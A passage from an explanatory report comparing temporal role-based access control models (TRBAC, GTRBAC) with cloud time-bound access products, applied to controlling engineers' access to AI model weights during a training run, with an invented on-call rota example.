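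The translation can also leave out part of the policy. Mondal and colleagues write that an active role can become disabled, but their printed algorithm has no transition from active to disabled. A model built from it couldn't show what happens when a role is disabled while someone is using it, which is one of the cases GTRBAC was meant to handle.

The other difficulty is the number of possible combinations of role states. Ten roles with three states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and twenty have about 3.5 billion, before counting users, permissions or the time. Not every combination is reachable, but the number still grows quickly. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that their two earlier methods slowed down as organizations grew.

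According to Arcile and André, the first of these, which Mondal and Sural published in 2008, kept verification fast by using one clock and a highly simplified version of TRBAC. Arcile and André report that the newer method, from *Security analysis of GTRBAC and its variants using model checking* (Mondal, Sural and Atluri, 2011), translates a GTRBAC policy automatically and offers several simplifications, depending on the property to be checked. An AI developer could similarly simplify its model by including only the roles that lead to access to the weights.

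### When administrators can change the policy

Searching a fixed policy is not enough if several people can change it. In *Security Analysis for Temporal Role Based Access Control* (2014), Uzun, Atluri and colleagues point out that large organizations can have thousands of roles and tens of thousands of users, too many for one security officer to manage. They therefore let other administrators assign some of the roles. Each administrator's powers may look harmless, but together they can give someone access that nobody intended.

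Uzun and colleagues start from an existing model of such powers. A rule for assigning users has the form (admin, Pos, Neg, *r*). It lets a holder of the role admin assign a user to *r* if she holds every role in Pos and none in Neg. Another kind of rule, (admin, *r*), lets an administrator remove users from *r*. An AI developer might have these four:

| Administrator | Power | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
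| Rota manager | Assign the checkpoint role | The user is on call and is not a release approver |
| Team lead | Remove the release-approval role | None |
| Team lead | Assign the release-approval role | The user is an engineer |
| Team lead | Assign the on-call role | The user is an engineer |

The first rule bars anyone who holds the release approval role from being given the checkpoint role, but the rule for assigning release approval has no matching condition. The lead can therefore remove an engineer's approval role, wait for the rota manager to assign her the checkpoint role, and then give the approval role back. She then holds both roles, although each administrator followed the rules.

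Reachability analysis looks for such sequences. It takes the current assignments, a user and a target role, and checks whether any series of permitted changes could give the user that role. Uzun and colleagues list related questions, such as whether a user could lose a role she needs, or whether a group could ever be left with no members. An AI developer could use the last question to check that somebody can always respond to a failure.

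Time complicates the search because roles, assignments and the links between roles can each have their own schedule. Uzun and colleagues break the problem into smaller ones that resemble ordinary RBAC, so they can use existing analysis tools. They propose two ways to divide the time, one based on the schedules of the administrative rules and the other on the schedules of the roles.

As a rough count, a user can hold any of 2²⁰ combinations of twenty roles, or about a million. If she can hold a different combination by day and by night, there are 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or about a trillion. When the two periods can be analysed separately, the program has only two problems of about a million combinations each. In *Temporal RBAC Security Analysis Using Logic Programming*, Jha, Sural and colleagues apply a different technique to temporal policies that several administrators can change.

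Expiring grants need this kind of analysis too, because somebody has to decide who can approve them. If an engineer and her lead can keep renewing a two-hour grant, the expiry time does little to limit her access. Even a developer with no scheduled roles could list the approval powers in the same form and search them for unwanted combinations.

### Can people finish their work in time?

A policy can fail because a role's active hours end before its holder finishes the job, even if the policy keeps every unauthorized person out. *Security Constraints in Temporal Role-Based Access-Controlled Workflows (Extended Version)* detects this problem by representing the hours of roles and the durations of tasks as points in time with limits on the gaps between them. A task may take anywhere from *x* to *y* hours, and nobody knows beforehand exactly how long. The schedule works if people can always choose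 when to start the next task, knowing only how long the earlier ones took, and still meet every limit.

If a role is open for *k* hours at a stretch, a task that needs it is sure to fit only if *k* ≥ *y*, where *y* is the longest the task can take, in hours. Suppose comparing two saved copies of a model usually takes four hours but can take seven. A six-hour opening is too short, since an engineer might lose access in the middle of the comparison. With an eight-hour opening, she would have to start within the first hour to be sure of finishing.

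The paper's example is a train that runs from London to Edinburgh and back. The driver role is open from 08:00 to 20:00. The outward journey takes four to five hours, and the train must wait at least an hour before returning. If the return journey also takes up to five hours, the whole trip can last 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 hours, so the train must leave by 09:00 to be sure of returning before the role closes.

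Another rule requires a driver who drives both ways to rest for at least two hours between the journeys. With one driver, the trip can last twelve hours, so the train has to leave at exactly 08:00. If it leaves at 09:00, the company needs a second driver available in case the outward journey is slow. An administrator who looked only at the role's hours would not notice the need for a second driver.

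The method can't process an endless timetable, so the administrator must choose a period with an end date. A week with a public holiday may need its own check. The analysis also leaves out run-time requests, since a security officer could use one to override any plan, so the result holds only if nobody disables a role in an emergency.

### Does the software follow the policy?

All of these checks examine the policy or a model of it, but the software that controls access may still contain errors. In *Conformance Testing of Temporal Role Based Access Control Systems*, Masood, Ghafoor and Mathur (2006) generate tests for the software from the policy. They describe the correct behaviour as a timed automaton whose moves are inputs, such as a request to activate a role, and outputs, such as the system's response. They then represent each time limit by two events, one that sets a timer and one that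 occurs when it expires. From this version they derive sequences of inputs and calculate when to send each input so that the sequence meets the policy's time limits. They run the tests and compare the results with the model.

Their medical example shows what a test might look like. At time 0, the system assigns Bob to the senior doctor role for four hours. At time 2, he activates the role and asks for three hours. His session should end at time 4, when the assignment expires, not at time 5. The policy also forbids anyone from holding the senior and trainee roles together, so the system should refuse to make Bob a trainee before time 4 and allow it from then on. A program that timed the session without checking when the assignment expires would fail this test.

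Masood and colleagues claim that their tests cover every fault in their fault model, a list of ways in which software might depart from the policy. They do not claim this for errors outside the list. The tests also send inputs and observe outputs only at multiples of a chosen time step, so they could miss a role that opens and closes between two observations.

A successful set of tests covers one policy, so an organization that changes its schedule every week would have to generate new tests each time or rely on separate tests of the software with a sample of policies. Masood and colleagues recommend testing with a sample to check the software in general, because there are infinitely many possible policies.

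Although the model is called TRBAC, its policies contain no recurring timetables or triggers. Each assignment or activation can have a maximum duration, after which the system removes it. The method therefore fits time-bound grants at least as well as scheduled roles. An AI developer that issues only expiring grants could use it to test whether access to the weights ends on time, including when an engineer's grant expires while they are still logged in.

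## How do the time-bound grants in use today work?

Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) offer software that issues time-bound grants. An employee asks for a role, usually gives a reason, waits for approval if the role needs it, and loses the role when the time runs out. These products leave more of the decision to people at the time of the request than TRBAC and GTRBAC, which apply rules that an administrator wrote in advance.

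### One grant from request to log entry

In Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager, an administrator first creates an entitlement, which lists who may request access, which roles they may request and how long they may keep them. It also sets whether they must give a reason and whether someone must approve the request. According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, the service revokes the roles when the time is up.

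A sample request in Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* looks much like one from an on-call engineer. At 03:08 an employee called Alex asks for one hour as a storage administrator, and gives the reason "Emergency service for outage". If a colleague approved it at 03:20, the grant would go through these stages:

| Time | What happens | Status of the grant |
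|---|---|---|
| 03:08 | Alex sends the request, and the service emails the approvers | Approval awaited |
| 03:20 | A colleague approves, and the service gives Alex the role with a time condition attached | Activating, then active |
| 04:20 | The hour ends, and the service removes the role | Ended |
| 30 days later | The service deletes its own record of the grant | None, though the audit log keeps the history for longer |

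Alex can end the grant early if the repair takes only twenty minutes. If nobody answers the request within 24 hours, it lapses and its status becomes "Expired". Google Cloud marks a grant that lasted its full duration as "Ended", so an auditor who searched for expired grants would find requests that never gave anyone access.

For riskier roles, an administrator can require two levels of approval in sequence, with up to five approvals at each. Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* warns that a request stays stuck if it needs more approvals than there are approvers, such as three approvals from a group with two members. For emergencies, Google Cloud suggests an entitlement that lets chosen responders start work without approval but still asks them for a reason.

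The sample request also contains a mistake. Its condition requires a resource's full name both to match a particular storage bucket and to begin with the path of a set of virtual machines. No name can do both, so the grant would give Alex access to nothing. An engineer who copied this condition during an outage would get an approved role but still be unable to open the file.

The audit log records who had the role, when, why and with whose approval, but not what the person did with it. AWS's equivalent tool displays the user's activity next to the request, but only for actions in the control plane, the part of a cloud service that creates and configures resources. A developer that wants to know which checkpoint an engineer read also needs to log reads of stored files.

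### Eligible and active assignments

Privileged Identity Management (PIM), a service in Microsoft Entra, has two kinds of role assignment. A user must activate an eligible assignment before using the role, while an active assignment needs no further step. Either kind can be permanent or have start and end dates.

| Assignment | Permanent | With start and end dates |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | The user can activate the role at any time | The user can activate the role only between the dates |
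| Active | The user always has the role's permissions | The user has the permissions throughout the period |

In PIM, an eligible assignment is close to role assignment in GTRBAC, and activating it is close to role activation. PIM has no counterpart to role enabling, because it has no schedule that makes a role available or unavailable to everyone who holds it. A permanent active assignment is ordinary standing access.

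The protection a permanent eligible assignment gives depends on what the user must do to activate it. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* lists the checks an administrator can turn on, including a second proof of identity, a written reason, a ticket number and approval by another person. Without a second proof of identity or an approver, the assignment protects against a stolen account little better than standing access does.

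AWS published a worked example for customers who use PIM to control access to AWS. In it, AWS makes a test user eligible for an on-call engineering role for a year, and each activation lasts one hour. The user must give a reason, but nobody has to approve the activation. The user could therefore activate the role again every hour.

PIM can also require an approved device, but it checks this only at activation, so the user can later sign in from another device and use the role there. Microsoft recommends a separate rule that always requires an approved device for people eligible for such roles. An administrator must also repeat the settings at each level of the organization's cloud resources, because a limit set on a whole subscription does not apply to the resource groups inside it.

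To guard against lockouts, PIM blocks the removal of the last active holder of either of Entra's two most important administrator roles. Uzun and colleagues' reachability analysis can test any role for the same problem.

### Approvers and reasons

AWS offers a free program called Temporary Elevated Access Management (TEAM), which customers install and run themselves. AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* describes the nine steps of a request, from signing in to reviewing the log. Each request covers one account and one set of permissions, and states a start time, a duration, a ticket number and a reason. Once someone approves the request, TEAM automatically activates the access at the start time.

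TEAM never lets people approve their own requests, but a colleague on the same team can approve them. If a request needs approval and nobody can give it, TEAM rejects the request immediately. This is better for the requester than Google Cloud's system, which leaves a request pending when there are too few possible approvers. However, TEAM assigns approvers to a whole account, regardless of which permissions are requested. A developer that kept its weights in the same account as less sensitive files couldn't use TEAM's approval policies to send only the requests for the weights to senior staff. It would need to keep the weights in a separate account.

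Customers can also buy a product from another company. AWS's *Temporary elevated access for Amazon Web Services accounts* lists products from CyberArk, Tenable and Okta, which AWS has tested against a common set of requirements. The requirements include a stated reason for the request, a ban on self-approval and a way for approvers to revoke access early.

These systems usually record the reason for a request without checking it. Neither PIM nor TEAM checks the ticket number, so an engineer can enter the number of a closed incident or make one up. An approver may notice, but may have little time to look during an outage at night. A false reason still helps investigators later because it shows that the user lied to get access.

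Google Cloud lets a program act as an approver and suggests having the program check the ticket in the customer's incident system before approving. The reason then becomes a context condition like those in the earlier models, and has the same weakness if the engineer can open the ticket herself.

### How long a grant can last

The three products set their limits in different ways:

| Product | Limit on one grant | Start time |
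|---|---|---|
| Microsoft PIM | The administrator sets a maximum of 1 to 24 hours for each activation | Immediate, or a later time chosen by the user |
| Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager | The administrator sets a maximum of up to 7 days | Immediate, or up to 7 days ahead |
| AWS TEAM | The request states the duration | The date and time in the request |

Microsoft's range applies to roles on its Azure cloud service. AWS gives the minimum for activating membership of a group as 30 minutes. Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* gives the seven-day maximum and a limit of 30 roles per entitlement. An entitlement that uses both limits would give someone 30 roles for a week, which barely fits the description of just-in-time access.

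These limits apply to single grants or activations, and users can ask again. In PIM, users can also request an extension before an assignment ends or a renewal afterwards, and an administrator must approve either. If a user gets a role through an access package that ends before the PIM assignment would, Microsoft ends the assignment when the package ends.

### What happens to an open session

When a grant expires, the system stops the user from starting new work with the role. Work already under way may continue, depending on how the service checks permissions.

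Google Cloud enforces the end of a grant with a condition that checks the time of each request, so a user can't extend access by keeping a window open. Changes to access take some time to spread through Google's systems, so neither the start nor the end of a grant is exact.

According to Microsoft, PIM removes an expired assignment within seconds, but an application may still have a record of the user's role. Many applications rely on an access token, a digital pass that Entra issues when the user signs in. Microsoft notes that after an administrator revokes someone's access, such an application keeps admitting the user until the token expires.

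On AWS, a grant and the sessions started under it expire separately. A TEAM grant sets the period during which the user can start sessions. An administrator sets the session length for each set of permissions, from one to twelve hours. A user who starts a one-hour session a minute before the grant ends can keep working for 59 minutes after it ends.

The delays add up when two systems work together. In AWS's example with PIM, the activation and the AWS session each last one hour, and the user's applications can take up to an hour to register that the activation has ended. If an engineer activates the role at 02:00, her activation ends at 03:00. She may still be able to start a session just before 04:00 that lasts until almost 05:00, so a one-hour grant can give her nearly three hours of access. This calculation is easy to get wrong, and AWS corrected its own account of it in June 2025.

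AWS's guidance is inconsistent about whether a TEAM session ends when its time expires. *Temporary Elevated Access Management*, a short page of security advice, says it does. The longer article on TEAM says it may not and explains why, so it is the safer guide. A customer can check its own settings with a test like those of Masood and colleagues, by starting a session just before a grant expires and seeing when the session stops working.

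### Recurring hours in cloud policies

Some cloud services can limit a role to recurring hours without issuing any grants. In Google Cloud, an administrator can attach a condition to the record that gives a user or group a role. The condition can check the hour, weekday or date of a request in any time zone, according to the *Attribute reference for IAM Conditions*. These conditions work with all Google Cloud services, including file storage.

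Google Cloud's *Configure temporary access* gives the example of a company whose staff may work only from 09:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday. The condition requires the hour to be at least 9 and at most 17, and the weekday to be from 1 to 5. The hour is still 17 at 17:59, so the rule admits people until then. Google Cloud points this out in its instructions for filling in a form and advises choosing 16 instead, but the text version of the same rule still uses 17. A similar example from the French cloud provider Scaleway requires the hour to be less than 17, so access ends at 17:00.

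A condition can also exclude public holidays. Google Cloud's *Configuring time and day access conditions* has a rule for shift workers that leaves out the fourth of July. TRBAC would need an extra rule to exclude a holiday. The administrator has to be careful with the numbering, because the functions count months from zero, which makes July month 6. One function for the day of the month also counts from zero, but another counts from one.

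Night shifts are harder to write as conditions. Suppose an on-call window runs from 21:00 to 09:00 and starts on each weekday evening. An administrator might require a weekday and an hour that is either at least 21 or less than 9. This admits the engineer early on Monday, in a shift that began on Sunday, and refuses her early on Saturday, halfway through Friday's shift. The condition looks at the day of the request, but the rota depends on the day the shift began. TRBAC avoids the problem because its expressions state when an interval starts and how long it lasts:

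all·Weeks + {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}·Days + 22·Hours ▷ 12·Hours

The twenty-second hour of the day begins at 21:00, so a twelve-hour period starting then ends at 09:00 the next morning, whatever day that is. In Google Cloud, the administrator has to handle the hours before and after midnight separately and move the weekday forward by one for the hours after midnight.

When a rota repeats every four weeks, the hour and weekday don't show which week of the cycle it is. The simplest solution is to list the start and end of each on-call week, which amounts to writing a series of time-bound grants into one rule.

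These conditions most resemble GTRBAC's timetables for role assignments. Each one applies to the assignment of a role to a particular user or group, and the role itself has no schedule. A condition can test the request, the resource and some facts about the user, but it can't respond when another role is enabled or count past uses. Conditions therefore cover the calendar constraints in the temporal models, but not triggers or activation limits.

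### Grants that follow the on-call rota

The simplest way to link grants to an on-call rota is to request them in advance. Google Cloud introduced scheduled grants partly for on-call shifts, and its two seven-day limits fit a weekly rota. An engineer can ask on Monday for a grant that starts the following Monday and lasts all week. Approvers can decide in working hours, but they must do so before the shift begins or the request lapses. PIM limits each activation to 24 hours, so the engineer would need seven activations to cover the week, unless an administrator gave her an active assignment with start and end dates.

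Like any timetable, a grant for the whole week covers many hours when she doesn't need access. The developer could add a condition to the entitlement so that the role works only from, say, 21:00 to 09:00, which would reduce her access from 168 hours to 7 × 12 = 84.

A better method is to use the rota to determine who may request access. Damian Sztankowski, in *How are you handling entitlement discovery in Google Cloud PAM at scale?*, describes such a system at a company that manages cloud services for many customers. Engineers on ordinary duty can request one of five typical entitlements, an on-call engineer can request only the on-call entitlement, and an off-duty engineer can request none. The company changes who is eligible through automated workflows in Okta, an identity management product. In GTRBAC's terms, the workflows schedule the assignment and the engineer's request activates the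 role, so even an engineer on duty has no access until she requests it.

The rota can also remove the need for approval. The marketing software company Emarsys uses Google Cloud's service and requires sign-off from a colleague or manager during business hours. According to Emarsys' *Privileged Access Management (PAM)*, the company grants full access without approval during on-call hours. This avoids waking a second person, and the grants still expire and leave a record. But a thief with a stolen account would prefer those hours too, because nobody has to approve access and few people are at work to notice. For access to weights, a developer might keep an approver on call as well.

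A program can act as approver and check the rota before it approves a request. Google Cloud allows both ordinary service accounts and AI agents to be approvers. With two levels of approval, the developer could have a program check the rota first and a person then judge the reason for the request. The person would see only requests from the engineer on duty, which would make a strange request easier to spot.

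### How the products compare with TRBAC and GTRBAC

Customers can add functions to any of these products with their own scripts. The table compares the standard settings each one offers. The Google Cloud column includes date and time conditions.

| Feature | TRBAC | GTRBAC | Microsoft PIM | Google Cloud | AWS TEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring windows | For roles | For roles, assignments and permissions | No, one start and end for each assignment | Yes, through conditions | No, one start and duration for each request |
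| Dependencies between roles | Triggers on enabling and disabling | Triggers, including on activations | No | No | No |
| Budget for total use | No | In hours or activations | No, only a limit on each activation | No, only a limit on each grant | No |
| Limit on simultaneous use | No | For the role or for one user | No | Ten open grants per user for each entitlement, and no limit across users | No |
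| Conflict rules | Priorities, and disabling wins a tie | The same, with further rules for activations and limits | An access package that ends first also ends the assignment | Refuses duplicate or overlapping grants | None between grants |
| Approval | No | No | Optional | Optional, in up to two levels | Optional, and never by the requester |
| Stated reason | No | No | Optional | Optional | Part of each request |

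The temporal models have most of the features in the upper rows, and the products have those in the last two. TRBAC and GTRBAC assume that an administrator can decide in advance who should have access and when. They don't include a step where a colleague reviews a request and can refuse it because the reason makes no sense. The products have that step but treat each grant almost independently of the others.

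PIM is an example of this independence. Microsoft's *Rules in PIM* lists 17 fixed rules that make up a role's policy, covering matters such as duration, approval and notification. An administrator can change the values in these rules, but none of the role settings makes one role wait for another or counts how many people are using a role.

Google Cloud limits each user to ten open grants, including requests still waiting for approval. The limit resembles GTRBAC's limits on simultaneous use, but it has little effect on security because twenty engineers could still all hold the same role at once. A developer that wanted only one person at a time to have access to a checkpoint would have to either leave the check to the approver or write a program for it.

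The products also have less need for conflict rules, because their standard settings don't let one grant forbid what another allows. A user with two overlapping grants has the permissions of both. This is easier to understand than GTRBAC's order of priorities, but closing one grant may not remove the user's access.

### What standards ask for

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers limits on hours in control AC-2(11), "Usage Conditions". Under this control, an organization enforces the conditions it has chosen on the accounts it has named. NIST gives days of the week, times of day and lengths of time as examples of conditions. Because the organization chooses the conditions, a TRBAC timetable, a Google Cloud condition and a two-hour grant could all satisfy the control, but so could a very loose rule, such as one that closes an account only on Sundays.

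The Australian Signals Directorate's *Role-Based Access Control*, part of a guide to setting up Microsoft's services, recommends using PIM to give administrators privileges only when they need them. For each role, it lists attributes that include a duration of at most 24 hours, an approver and an incident ticket. AWS also advises customers not to give permanent access for occasional tasks such as troubleshooting, and to have a different employee audit the temporary permissions.

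Guidance on model weights emphasizes who has access more than when. A timetable helps only partly with RAND's advice to authorize fewer people. If four engineers share an on-call rota, only one can reach the weights at a time, but the developer must still vet four people and protect four accounts.

Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, developers should authorize only the people and software that need access to a model's parameters, or weights. They should enforce this with multi-factor authentication and audit it at least every six months. An unneeded permission could remain for almost six months between audits. Expiring grants would remove it much sooner, without an audit.

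### What AI developers disclose

AI developers publish general descriptions of their security but withhold many details because they could help attackers. Some descriptions mention time limits, while others cover only approval, authentication and monitoring.

In a 2023 post on the security of advanced models, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems and that staff be required to ask a coworker for time-limited access, giving a reason. This was advice to the industry and does not show how Anthropic's own system worked. When Anthropic announced stricter protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025, it listed two-person authorization for access to weights, which sets how many people must approve access but not how long it lasts.

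Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is broader. It recommends security levels from RAND's scale according to how dangerous a model's abilities are. Each level describes the kind of attacker the protections should withstand, but doesn't set when staff can have access.

*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the most concrete account of expiring grants for weights. It describes AccessManager, an internal service that sends each access request to the approvers named in a policy. Employees need approval from more than one person to access storage that contains model weights. For sensitive resources, the grant expires after a set period unless someone renews it.

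AccessManager also let employees search for the resource they needed, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model would suggest a role that gave access to it. This was meant to steer them away from broad roles that covered far more than their task. The requester checked the suggestion, and approvers checked it again if the policy required them to. A wrong suggestion could get through if everyone who checked it accepted it without thinking.

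The protection from expiry depends on how long a grant lasts and whether a renewal needs the same approvals as the first request. OpenAI published neither detail. A two-hour grant that several people must approve again each time would be close to just-in-time access, while a 90-day grant that the holder can renew with a click would differ little from standing access.

AccessManager was one of several security layers. OpenAI used role-based access control for the software that runs its training jobs, and kept the storage for weights on private network connections. It also blocked outgoing traffic from the research environment except to approved destinations. That block still works while a grant is active, when an expiry time gives no protection.

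OpenAI's newer description, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, doesn't mention expiry times. The framework, written to comply with Californian law and the European code, lists encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logging as protections for unreleased weights. Only authorized staff may reach the parameters through software interfaces, and OpenAI regularly reviews these permissions and limits the rate of access. OpenAI describes the list as incomplete, so it may still use expiring grants, but the framework doesn't commit the company to them.

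## How would access to weights during a training run be scheduled each way?

A developer choosing between a schedule of roles and expiring grants first needs to know how often an engineer has to open a checkpoint. In published accounts of large training runs, hardware fails constantly and people step in fairly often, but only some of those people need to read the weights.

### How often a run needs a person

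The best-known figures, now dated, come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its largest Llama 3 model. The training job stopped 466 times in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance or for changes to settings and data. Automation handled almost all the rest, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times, or about once every 18 days.

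Meta's later figures look similar, although the difficult cases take longer. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions to a job on about 32,000 GPUs. Automation often handled them well. The main exceptions were 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors, including silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case they found 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped to enormous values. They also repeated the same training steps on different machines and compared the checkpoints, which, like inspecting parameters, requires access to the weights.

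Engineers also stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes two production runs on 9,600 GPUs. Engineers interrupted one of them 20 times in three months to change the code or the data, and the other 31 times in a single month. Nobody has to open a checkpoint for these changes, because the company's recovery software installs the new code and restarts the job, in about a minute on average. Faults with no clear cause took far longer. Engineers spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one stalled job by hand, and more than eight hours running tests to find the GPUs behind a case of silent corruption.

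Smaller clusters may depend more on people. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a 504-GPU cluster where training went down 14 times in 55 days. People carried out 17 of the 21 recoveries it analyses. The median manual recovery took 3.3 hours and the longest took 53, because some failures came at night or at a weekend. The four automatic recoveries had a median of 1.9 hours, but four cases are too few for a firm comparison.

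Much of the manual work needs no access to weights. *L4* (2025), a study of failed training jobs, found that 89.9% of cases required detailed manual analysis of logs, which a developer can store separately from the checkpoints. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of the Salamandra language models had to submit a new job by hand after every interruption. An engineer can submit a job without being able to read the checkpoint it loads.

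A developer with good automation might therefore need a person to read checkpoints only a few times in two months. New hardware or an unstable model could raise the number considerably.

### An invented training run

The comparison below uses an invented case. A developer trains a model for 60 days, from Sunday 3 January to Wednesday 3 March 2027. Two of the ten engineers on the run, Ruth and Daniel, alternate weeks on call, and the other eight help when asked. On twelve occasions someone has to read a checkpoint, usually to compare two saved copies. Judging by Meta's figures, twelve is high for a large developer.

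The training program saves and loads checkpoints throughout the run, so it has its own role, which stays open for all 60 days under both arrangements below. An attacker who took over the program's account would have access to the weights under either one.

### The GTRBAC policy, line by line

The policy has two roles for people. OnCall lets its user see alarms, read logs and restart the job. An engineer may need it at any point in her shift. CheckpointReader lets its user read this run's checkpoints. Separating the roles lets the developer tightly limit access to the weights without limiting routine work.

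The rota needs a custom calendar, TwoWeeks, which groups weeks in pairs. GTRBAC shares the notation of TRBAC, in which Bertino and colleagues build new calendars from a reference moment. Here that moment must be the start of 3 January. If the administrator chose 10 January instead, the policy would admit Daniel and Ruth in each other's weeks.

In the policy, I stands for the outer bounds [1/3/2027, 3/3/2027], with the month first.

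| Line | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (I, all·Days, enable OnCall) | The on-call role is open throughout the run |
| 2 | (I, all·TwoWeeks + 1·Weeks, assign Ruth to OnCall) | Ruth may use it in weeks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 |
| 3 | (I, all·TwoWeeks + 2·Weeks, assign Daniel to OnCall) | Daniel may use it in weeks 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
| 4 | (I, all·Days, assign *u* to CheckpointReader), for each engineer *u* | All ten engineers may use the checkpoint role when it is open |
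| 5 | activate OnCall for Ruth → enable CheckpointReader, and the same for Daniel | The checkpoint role opens when the on-call engineer takes up her role |
| 6 | deactivate OnCall for Ruth → disable CheckpointReader, and the same for Daniel | It closes when she gives her role up |
| 7 | (1 hour, activeR_max CheckpointReader) | Each activation lasts at most an hour |
| 8 | (I, all·Weeks, (4 hours, activeR_total CheckpointReader)) | All users together get four active hours in each calendar week |

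Lines 2 and 3 omit the length of each interval, which the notation allows when that length is one unit of the last calendar named. As in Joshi and colleagues' examples, each timetable covers exactly the periods it names. A program that followed their formal rules literally would also need lines to close the role and remove each assignment when its period ends.

Line 8 follows the calendar so Ruth can't renew the four hours by signing out of OnCall and back in. Line 7 mainly covers sessions somebody forgets to close.

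Lines 5 and 6 can't contradict themselves, because nothing that happens to CheckpointReader affects OnCall. The policy therefore passes the safeness check.

Few teams would hand over at midnight on a Saturday. For a handover at 09:00 on Mondays, Ruth's expression would be

all·TwoWeeks + 2·Days + 10·Hours ▷ 168·Hours

and Daniel's would have 9·Days in place of 2·Days. The week's length is now in hours because Hours is the last calendar named. With this timetable nobody would be on call for the first 33 hours of the run, so the administrator would have to add a line for them.

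Line 6 works when Ruth signs out of OnCall, but it may not work if her week ends while she is still signed in. Removing her assignment ends her activation, but the 2005 article doesn't list losing an assignment among the things that can cause an event. That deactivation might therefore not fire the trigger, and CheckpointReader would then stay open with nobody on call. An extra line that closes the role at each handover would prevent this.

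### Who gets in when the role opens

A worse flaw is that the policy lets all ten engineers read the checkpoints whenever one of them activates OnCall. If Ruth activates it at 03:10 one night, line 5 enables CheckpointReader, and line 4 has assigned all ten engineers to that role. A thief with Daniel's password can then get in during Ruth's week. She may well keep OnCall active for most of her shift to watch the alarms, so the checkpoint role could be available to ten people nearly all the time.

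The weekly budget still applies, but other people can use it up. If three colleagues activate the role while Ruth is using it, the four sessions together exhaust the week's budget in an hour. A thief could exhaust it only to stop her from making a repair.

The administrator can fix the flaw in several ways. The simplest is to assign Ruth and Daniel to CheckpointReader only in their own weeks, by copying lines 2 and 3. Another is to have a trigger assign the role to a particular person, so that when Ruth activates OnCall, the system assigns only Ruth to CheckpointReader.

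GTRBAC also has a hierarchy made for this situation, which Joshi and colleagues call an activation-time hierarchy. A user can activate the junior role only if she has already activated the senior one. A stricter version requires both roles to be active in the same session. If OnCall is senior to CheckpointReader, nobody needs a direct assignment to CheckpointReader. That role can stay enabled throughout the run, and the hierarchy replaces lines 4 to 6. The rest of this comparison uses this corrected policy.

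The correction also blocks the eight engineers who sometimes help. If Ruth needs one of them to look at a checkpoint, an administrator has to assign that engineer to OnCall for a few hours. That assignment is a time-bound grant, so even a developer that schedules its roles would probably need some grants.

### The same access as expiring grants

To provide the same access through grants, the developer would create one entitlement for reading the run's checkpoints and add a short script that follows the rota:

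1. The script makes whoever is on call eligible to request access and removes everyone else's eligibility.
2. When Ruth needs a checkpoint, she submits a request with the incident number, her reason and the files she wants to read.
3. A second person on call, perhaps from the security team, approves or refuses the request.
4. The grant ends after a fixed time, or earlier if she hands it back.

The developer has to choose a fixed length for the grant. One hour matches line 7 of the policy, but Ruth would have to ask again during a long repair. Eight hours would cover most repairs, but the grant would stay open long after a short repair ended.

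This arrangement has no counterpart to line 8. Each approver decides on a single request, and nothing limits the total.

### Six things that could go wrong

The run's plans will probably change before it ends. The table compares how the corrected policy and the grants cope with six events.

| Event | GTRBAC policy | Expiring grants |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Daniel swap weeks 3 and 4 | The administrator adds four temporary lines | The script follows the edited rota |
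| The run overruns by five days | Access stops on 3 March until the administrator changes the bounds | Requests work as before |
| The run ends ten days early | Access continues until 3 March | No access without a new request |
| The job crashes at 03:00 | Ruth gets in at once | Ruth waits for an approver |
| The developer dismisses Ruth while she is reading a checkpoint | Removing her assignment ends her session, but the timetable restores the assignment | An administrator must revoke the grant, or it runs out |
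| The weekly budget runs out during a repair | The system cuts Ruth off until Sunday | She has no budget and can ask again |

Two of the temporary lines for the swap assign Daniel in week 3 and Ruth in week 4, and the other two remove Ruth in week 3 and Daniel in week 4. The removals override the recurring assignments even at equal priority. If an administrator wrote only the two temporary assignments, both engineers would have access in both weeks. The grants have an advantage here only because a script reads the rota. A similar script could write the GTRBAC lines, and a developer that issued its grants in advance would have to cancel and reissue them after a swap.

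When the run overruns, the administrator must change the end date in every line that has one. If she forgets Ruth's assignment, Ruth will notice as soon as she can't get in, but if she forgets line 8, the weekly limit disappears after 3 March and probably nobody will notice. Setting the dates once, as a shared value, avoids both mistakes. In a similar lapse reported by Lablup, nobody renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement, and automatic restarts failed for hours. Grants can fail the same way if the entitlement behind them has an end date.

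If the run finishes on day 50, the finished model is already in storage and the on-call engineers have no training job left to repair. The schedule still lets them activate CheckpointReader during the next 240 hours, for up to eight active hours. A program that detects the end of the job could request that the role be closed, but CheckpointReader's counterpart to line 1 would reopen it at the next clock tick, so the administrator would have to move the bounds earlier. With grants, an engineer can still request access after day 50, but the approver can refuse because the run is over.

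The schedule handles the 03:00 crash better, because Ruth can sign in, activate both roles and start work without waiting for an approver. If an approver took twenty minutes to wake up and read her request, a cluster of Lablup's size would lose 504 × ⅓ = 168 GPU-hours, and one of ByteDance's size would lose 3,200. In both arrangements, something outside the access system has to report the crash. With GTRBAC, the developer could let its monitoring program send a request that opens CheckpointReader after a crash, so that the role stayed closed on nights without one. But the monitoring program's account could then open the role at any time, so the developer would have to protect that account too.

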